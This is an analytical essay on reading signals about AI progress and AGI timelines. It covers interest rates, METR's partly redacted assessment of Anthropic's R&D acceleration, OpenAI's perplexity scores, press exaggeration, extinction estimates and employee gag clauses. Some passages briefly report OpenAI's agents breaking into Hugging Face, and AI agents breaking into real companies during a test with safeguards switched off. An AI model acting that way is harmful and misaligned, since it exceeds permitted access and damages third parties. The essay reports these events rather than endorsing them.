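Caplan's bet amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Anyone who expects the world to end, or to become enormously rich, has a similar reason to borrow from a bank and spend the money now. If many people expected this, they would save less and borrow more, which would raise interest rates. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore proposed using long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) to find out what investors believe about AI.

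In a simple version of the theory, the real interest rate is the sum of people's impatience, the annual chance of extinction, and the expected growth of consumption. If impatience is 1% and expected growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 10%, it rises to 11%. If they instead expect a 5% annual chance of extinction, it rises to 8%. Because both expectations raise the rate, a high rate doesn't show which one investors hold, but a low rate suggests that they hold neither.

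According to Björkegren, Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields fell around the release of leading AI models. The releases of 2023 and 2024 together left yields an estimated 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, compared with an average of about 4.25%. Under the theory, this means that investors came to consider extreme outcomes less likely, or to expect slower growth, while public forecasts were predicting AGI sooner than before.

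Björkegren repeated the analysis with 47 releases, including many models with open weights. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release, as before, but rose by about the same amount around the typical open one, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Metaculus forecasts of AGI moved similarly around both types of release, so a change in its expected date doesn't easily explain the difference. Investors might have expected open models to spread the gains more widely, or to make more companies borrow money for equipment. Björkegren also warned that other events might have moved the markets on those dates.

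Bond traders can't see a laboratory's secrets. An employee who knows them might trade on them, but would need a huge amount of money to move the price of US government debt. Low interest rates are therefore evidence of what most investors believe, but only weak evidence of what a few hundred researchers know.

### METR at Anthropic

Taylor suggested that someone with a dangerous secret could share it with a person both sides trusted, who could then tell the other side how serious it was. METR served as this kind of intermediary at Anthropic in 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October and, over the same period, studied data on how the company trained its models, how much computing power it used and how its unreleased models performed. METR used this evidence to estimate that Anthropic was progressing about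 twice as fast as before.

In return for the access, METR let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez pointed out that this included much of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

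Anthropic's explanation was much like the one in Taylor's essay. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Outsiders would have struggled to reach METR's conclusion from public information. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and had otherwise continued at its old pace. In the system card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. Including newer, unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from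 1.5 to 2.8.

Some of Anthropic's internal measures were much less reliable. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by as much. A programmer who finishes a day's work in an hour may still wait a week for an experiment to run. In May METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and had judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

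### A secret that made AGI look further away

Taylor worried that secrecy would make AGI seem nearer than it was, but at Anthropic the error was in the opposite direction. The company had set a threshold, the point at which AI helps it make two years' progress in one, and planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI had sped up its progress considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

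Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

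Anthropic's public statement was defensible, because 1.97 is less than two. Though accurate, it left a wrong impression, since most readers would have imagined a figure well below the threshold. Anthropic had an interest in that impression, because crossing the threshold would raise awkward questions about whether its precautions were ready. But it also had an interest in looking fast, because it was about to sell shares to the public. An outsider who knew only these incentives could not have predicted which way the company would err.

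METR's position makes its judgement more credible. KSL reported that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for these assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR had already criticised Anthropic in public. thezvi also noted that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. That gives the finding more weight than if it had confirmed a view the team had long held.

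thezvi asked why so many people changed their minds when METR reported, since employees of AI companies had been saying for months that their private information was alarming. He thought these people had previously made a mistake. They need not have. In the earlier example, an organisation's announcement raised the chance that it had strong evidence from 10% to 18%. Suppose a trusted evaluator then examines the evidence, and would call it strong 80% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the evaluator calls it strong, the estimate rises from 18% to 64%. Someone who barely reacted to the company and reacted sharply to METR may have been reasoning perfectly well.

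When a trusted evaluator reviews secret evidence, the public sees the evaluator's judgement but not the evidence. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. If the evidence had been public, hundreds of people could have looked for an interpretation that METR had missed. METR also measured how fast well-specified tasks were getting easier for Anthropic's models, which does not establish when AGI will arrive.

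### OpenAI's perplexity scores

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that companies normally keep private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

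A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its figures translate into typical probabilities (strictly, geometric averages) as follows:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associated with it |
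|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could converse fluently |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, which he could not name |

Pachocki wrote that "as soon as 2027 we could conceivably see" an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. "Conceivably" isn't a probability, and nobody has said what would count as an avalanche. He based the claim partly on watching a model answer one open mathematical question after another, and he expected that the same could happen in AI research. Outsiders can now read many of the mathematical results, but mathematics is a doubtful guide to AI research because a proof needs no experiments. Pachocki conceded that AI research relies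 more on experiments.

Pachocki also wanted developers to agree on a perplexity level that they would not pass until they had better ways to monitor AI. Altman backed this, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. But Pachocki gave no initial limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

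Perplexity has serious gaps as a measure of intelligence. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observed that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, mainly because the company trained them to reason at length after pretraining. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed all of that progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so even an accurate forecast of perplexity would not give a date for AGI.

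Log-perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, for a total of 800. Another model predicts the passage equally well, with the same total, but divides it into 900 tokens, so its score is 0.89 and it looks worse. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, suggested dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes instead, which removes this problem.

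OpenAI measured its scores on its internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. A newer model might do well because it has learned from similar code rather than because it is more intelligent. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from the way it was measured, and OpenAI admitted it had little test data. Microsoft got permission to use the same data and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This compares the two companies' models but doesn't confirm OpenAI's figures.

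Nathan Calvin, another commentator, suspected that Anthropic's equivalent scores were among the material it had redacted from METR's report. He argued that the scores could not be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish its own. Anthropic might have had a legal reason to wait. thezvi noted that securities law restricted what it could say until 14 December, after its sale of shares. An outside evaluator could avoid much of the difficulty by keeping a collection of text that no developer had seen, testing each company's base model on it, and publishing only the scores. thezvi reports that OpenAI has since said it will allow some form of embedded evaluators. They could run such a test without revealing how any company trained its models.

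## How public statements and the press shape expectations

Most people get their idea of when AGI will arrive from the news, and few will ever read METR's assessment of Anthropic or compare perplexity scores. The news depends on what companies announce and what their employees feel free to say. These expectations can change how fast AI develops, because investors, students and governments act on them.

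### Promises that become targets

The sociology of expectations is the study of how claims about a technology's future affect its development. Harro van Lente set out many of its ideas in his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, and Borup, Brown and colleagues, including van Lente, reviewed the field in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). They argue that a promise attracts money and allies that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Once funders and partners have made plans that depend on it, the people who made the promise have to keep it, and rivals feel they must match it. The work they do as a result makes the promised outcome more likely.

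Moore's law is the usual example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for at least ten years. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. No law of nature required the doubling to continue, but from the early 1990s the industry published roadmaps, years in advance, of what each kind of supplier would have to achieve to sustain it. Makers of chipmaking machines could develop new ones with some confidence that customers would want them, and a chipmaker that planned for slower progress could expect to lose sales.

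It is hard to know how much difference Moore's prediction that chip density would keep doubling made, since smaller components were profitable anyway and there was no chip industry without such a prediction to compare with. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up the doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. One would expect this increase if companies treated the predicted schedule as a target, but revenue from growing demand for chips could also have paid for the researchers.

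Promises can't remove technical limits. Intel expected the design of its Pentium 4 processor, introduced in 2000, to reach 10 GHz eventually, but faster versions produced too much heat. Intel cancelled a 4 GHz model in 2004, and the fastest Pentium 4 it sold ran at 3.8 GHz. The company had the same money, suppliers and rivals that were keeping Moore's law going, so a lack of confident expectations can't explain the failure.

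If AGI mainly requires more computing power, executives who say it is near may make it arrive sooner by persuading investors to pay for data centres. If it instead requires a new idea, the money can fund more researchers but can't ensure that they find the idea by 2030. By contrast, if a warning of disaster leads governments to slow AI down, the disaster may never happen, and people may later think the warning was exaggerated.

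### The perceptron

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy, which funded his research, showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network that ran as a program on an IBM computer. After fifty trials it had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected such a machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

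Rosenblatt later compared the journalists who covered his work to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But the Times had attributed the prediction of a conscious machine to the Navy, which sponsored the research, so the reporter had at most passed on the sponsor's exaggeration. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* proved that simple perceptrons could not learn certain distinctions, however long they trained. Much larger networks with many layers eventually learned to talk and write, but the Navy had almost no reason to predict a conscious machine from one that sorted two kinds of card.

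### How exaggeration gets into the news

The best evidence on where exaggeration begins comes from health research. *The Association between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the research papers they described and the 668 news stories that resulted. A claim counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

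| Type of exaggeration | Share of relevant press releases | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Treating a correlation as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, but much more often it was already in the press release. The study doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated stories, because a press officer and a reporter might each exaggerate an exciting result independently. It also did not count any exaggeration in the papers themselves.

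Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage. Adams and colleagues (2019) then ran a randomised trial, *Claims of Causality in Health News*, in which they edited some of 312 British press releases to match the strength of the evidence. About 55% of releases got coverage, whether or not their main claims were assigned to be edited. Press officers can apparently describe weak results accurately without losing much publicity.

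These percentages may not hold for AI, because a university press release usually accompanies a peer-reviewed paper, while an AI company may give reporters only its own post and system card.

Companies also influence what findings there are to announce. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta employees alleged that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children using its virtual-reality products, and that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. The company answered that any deletions would have protected children's privacy. Relying on independent professors may not fully solve the problem, because a company can influence research without paying anyone to change their mind. If it funds only academics whose honest views already suit it, those academics will publish more, win promotion and become the obvious people for reporters to call. Bak-Coleman and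 colleagues call this "industrial selection".

In 2018, British reporting on AI relied heavily on companies. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed 760 articles that six news outlets published in the first eight months of that year. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures predate ChatGPT and may not reflect coverage today. Counting industry sources also doesn't show whether a story favoured AI companies. In September 2026, for example, many of the people warning reporters about these companies worked for one or had just left.

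Headlines can state a prediction more firmly than the paper they report on. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a paper on making AGI safe, which described dates as highly uncertain but found it "plausible" that powerful AI systems would exist by 2030. *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (Nolan, 2025) said in its text that AGI "could" arrive by then, but its headline presented this as a prediction that it will. *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (Axios, 2025) covered the same paper without a date in its headline. An event with a 20% or a 60% chance can be called plausible, but a reader of the first headline would probably have assumed a chance well above either.

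Ecker and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, found that misleading headlines affected what people remembered and inferred from articles they had read, even though the articles contained the correct information.

### Probabilities of extinction

AI researchers use the slang term "p(doom)" for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, often human extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a figure of 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug, but estimates of the risk from planes are based on many flights and a record of crashes, and there is no such record for superintelligent AI.

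Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive, was unusually frank when Fortune (2026) asked for her own estimate of the risk. She said "It's not zero" and that anything more precise would be guessing, but she thought it would be irresponsible not to discuss the risk. The article also gave an estimate of 10% to 20% within three decades from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton may have thought much harder about the question than most people, but his range is also a judgement. Amodei's often-quoted 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive.

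News reports can also attribute one person's estimate to someone else. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced that he had resigned, partly because the people building AI believed that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could kill all humans* (Abraham and Kalia, 2026) reported that his colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance that AI could kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. *'We need more time'* (The Indian Express, 2026) then gave the 10% figure as Coxon's belief and his reason for quitting. Coxon may well have agreed with it, but the two men had named different periods. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030.

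The conditions attached to a prediction can also get lost. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it "without more robust alignment", meaning better ways to make AI do what its developers intend. In that case, he wrote, most people could die. Someone who is confident that researchers will solve alignment first can accept both claims and still think extinction unlikely.

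### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Some critics think it hardly matters whether such estimates are sound, because talking about extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, makes this case against AI executives in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In March 2023 some of them, including Musk, called for a pause in developing new language models, but none paused. At the time, European politicians were negotiating a law that dealt with discrimination and other current problems. AlgorithmWatch suspects that the executives wanted to make these problems look small and themselves look indispensable.

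Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the public responds in this way. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only convenient results. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits, then answered questions about the risks.

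Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them much more to begin with. Evidently, people can become more worried about one AI risk without becoming less worried about others.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, but AlgorithmWatch is mainly concerned with politicians. Unlike a survey participant, who can worry about everything at once, a parliament has to choose which bill to debate and an editor which story to print. The experiments also measured answers soon after people had read a few headlines, and months of coverage might have a different effect. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 with rules on current harms, so any attempt to distract lawmakers didn't prevent the law, though it could have weakened it.

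Readers seem to stay interested in news stories that include caveats. In *Caveats in Science-Based News Stories Communicate Caution without Lowering Interest*, Bott and colleagues (2019) gave participants stories with and without warnings, such as that more research was needed. Participants noticed the caution and found the stories just as interesting. Most of the stories were about health, and people reading out of curiosity may react differently from people deciding whether to share a post.

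### The statements of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the industry to slow the development of its most advanced systems. Altman and Musk endorsed it. In *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post*, Wu (2026) called this a rare show of unity. Seventeen days after the essay appeared, six technology companies signed a safety accord with President Trump. The timing alone does not show that the essay led to the accord.

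| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. Bilal Chughtai leaves Google DeepMind. |
| 12 August | METR begins interviewing staff at Anthropic. |
| Late August | Josh Engels leaves Google DeepMind for METR. |
| By 9 September | Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic. |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay. |
| 12–15 September | Altman and Musk endorse it, Engels and Chughtai explain why they left, and Trump dismisses the calls for regulation. |
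| 29 September | Trump and the six companies sign the accord. |

News reports described a growing number of researchers speaking out, with Chughtai as the latest. But Chughtai and Engels had left before Coxon's announcement, so it can't have prompted their departures. It may have prompted them to explain publicly why they left, or made reporters more interested in their explanations. A month earlier, a little-known engineer's post about his career might not have made the news.

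Amodei's essay had its clearest effect on Altman. One of Amodei's three steps was to give independent auditors the same access to advanced models as employees have. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised to match the commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). This resembles van Lente's account, in which one company's promise becomes a standard for its rivals. Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment in the post. METR's researchers had already been interviewing Anthropic staff for a month, so the essay wasn't the beginning there either.

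Trump called the industry's request for regulation a "hoax". He thought AI needed no guardrail other than a strong, smart president, according to Axios (*Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). Two weeks later he signed a voluntary accord, which companies can break without legal penalty. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

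The accord's auditors resemble those Amodei proposed, which is better evidence of his influence than the timing. But people had suggested outside audits for years, and the essay mainly argued for slowing AI down, which auditors alone wouldn't do. A voluntary accord also let Trump respond to public alarm without supporting regulation. Records of the negotiations could help settle whether the essay led to the accord. If officials had drafted the accord before 12 September, the essay can't have been its origin.

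Executives' warnings haven't reliably changed policy before. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Ibrahim signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. By April 2025, Axios reported, governments had become much less interested in AI's risks, and the US vice-president had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. A major difference in 2026 was that AI agents had broken into real companies. One comparison can't prove that this mattered more than Amodei's essay, but the break-ins gave the companies, the public and the White House reasons to act even without it.

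Employees may have been another cause. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that OpenAI's researchers claimed to have helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. Brockman also cancelled a $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. The best researchers are scarce, so companies have a strong reason to keep them happy. OpenAI replied that it ultimately based its policies on what it was seeing in its own technology. Curi's sources also thought companies had accepted that some regulation was coming and wanted to make it as favourable as possible. All these explanations can be partly true, but the people giving them have an interest in being credited with good judgement.

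### What employees may say

AI researchers said a great deal in public that autumn, but their statements were not a representative sample of their opinions. Curi described largely permissive policies that let leading researchers share their successes and attack rivals on X, but researchers take a greater risk when they criticise their own employer.

Suppose that 70 of a laboratory's 100 researchers think its announcements are fair and 30 think they are exaggerated. If half of the satisfied researchers post their opinion but only a tenth of the critics do, the public will see 35 favourable posts and 3 critical ones. A reader who counted the posts would think that 92% of the researchers thought the announcements were fair.

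Some of the pressure on staff to stay quiet comes from contracts. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI dropped the requirement. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to let them warn the public. The letter pointed out that companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems' abilities and risks (Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*).

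A similar dispute began at Google DeepMind in October 2026. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. The same day a former colleague, Andreas Kirsch, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that he had complained formally in September without result. Other British employees then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause.

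On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left. Google also removed the lifelong part from new employees' contracts, but it did not say whether it would amend existing contracts, as employees wanted. An executive's assurance is easier to withdraw than a contract is to change, and employees can't know who will be in charge if they want to speak in 2030.

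The clause may never have been fully enforceable. British law overrides any contract term that would stop an employee from making a protected disclosure, which is roughly a report in the public interest of a crime, a breach of the law, a danger to health and safety, or a few other failures. The conditions are stricter for going to the press than for telling an employer. A warning that a model is dangerous might qualify, but an opinion that the company's date for AGI is absurd probably wouldn't. Few engineers would want to risk a lawsuit to find out whether the law protected them. One employee suspected that an unenforceable clause existed "to basically intimidate people", according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

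*Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) quotes Kirsch as writing that staff were "scared to speak out" because of their contracts. Google replied that employees could safely raise concerns through its own channels. Internal complaints may help the company correct a problem, but they don't inform the public.

The September statements are at least consistent with Kirsch's account. Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, accused them of "gambling with our lives". Engels and Chughtai, who had left Google DeepMind, warned about AI in general and the race between companies, but their reported remarks didn't single out Google for blame. They may have thought well of Google, since Engels wrote that he had enjoyed his work there. The clause found in British contracts also may not have applied to either of them.

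On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi took this as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent. But a company that punishes leaks may still welcome disagreement, and outsiders who don't know what the information was will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI was punishing a leak or dissent.

Company spokespeople also leave things out. Dex Hunter-Torricke helped DeepMind with its public messaging in the years after ChatGPT came out, and left in late 2025 to campaign for restraining the industry. He told TIME that he "only told half the story" in his career as a spokesman. His new work also depends on persuading people, so his account of the industry needs checking too. Still, a reporter who gets an accurate answer from a press office should ask what it left out.

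### What reporters can do

A reporter covering an AI announcement should read the paper or system card as well as the press release, and an editor should keep its qualifications in the headline. The health studies suggest that keeping them drives away few readers. If a company calls AGI by 2030 plausible, the headline shouldn't say that the company predicts it. The story should also give the company's definition of AGI and any probability it has stated. A story that cites an estimate of extinction risk should say who made it, what outcome and period it covers, and whether it came from data or intuition.

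When a company publishes safety test results, reporters can ask whether it tested the same model, with the same safeguards, that its employees were using. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI told reporters that companies sometimes run their newest models internally with safeguards switched off, so published safety tests may not represent how staff use them. He was speaking generally, according to Gioino (2026) in *'We can't trust them completely'*, but OpenAI had confirmed that it switched off safeguards during the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

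A reporter should use at least one source who has no job, shares or research funding from an AI company, and should disclose any such interests the other sources have. When a researcher resigns, the reporter should give the date of departure as well as the date of the post, so that scattered departures don't look like a sudden exodus. It also helps to ask former employees whether they have signed an agreement not to criticise the company. If they have, the reporter should tell readers, because the agreement may explain why the person didn't comment on something.
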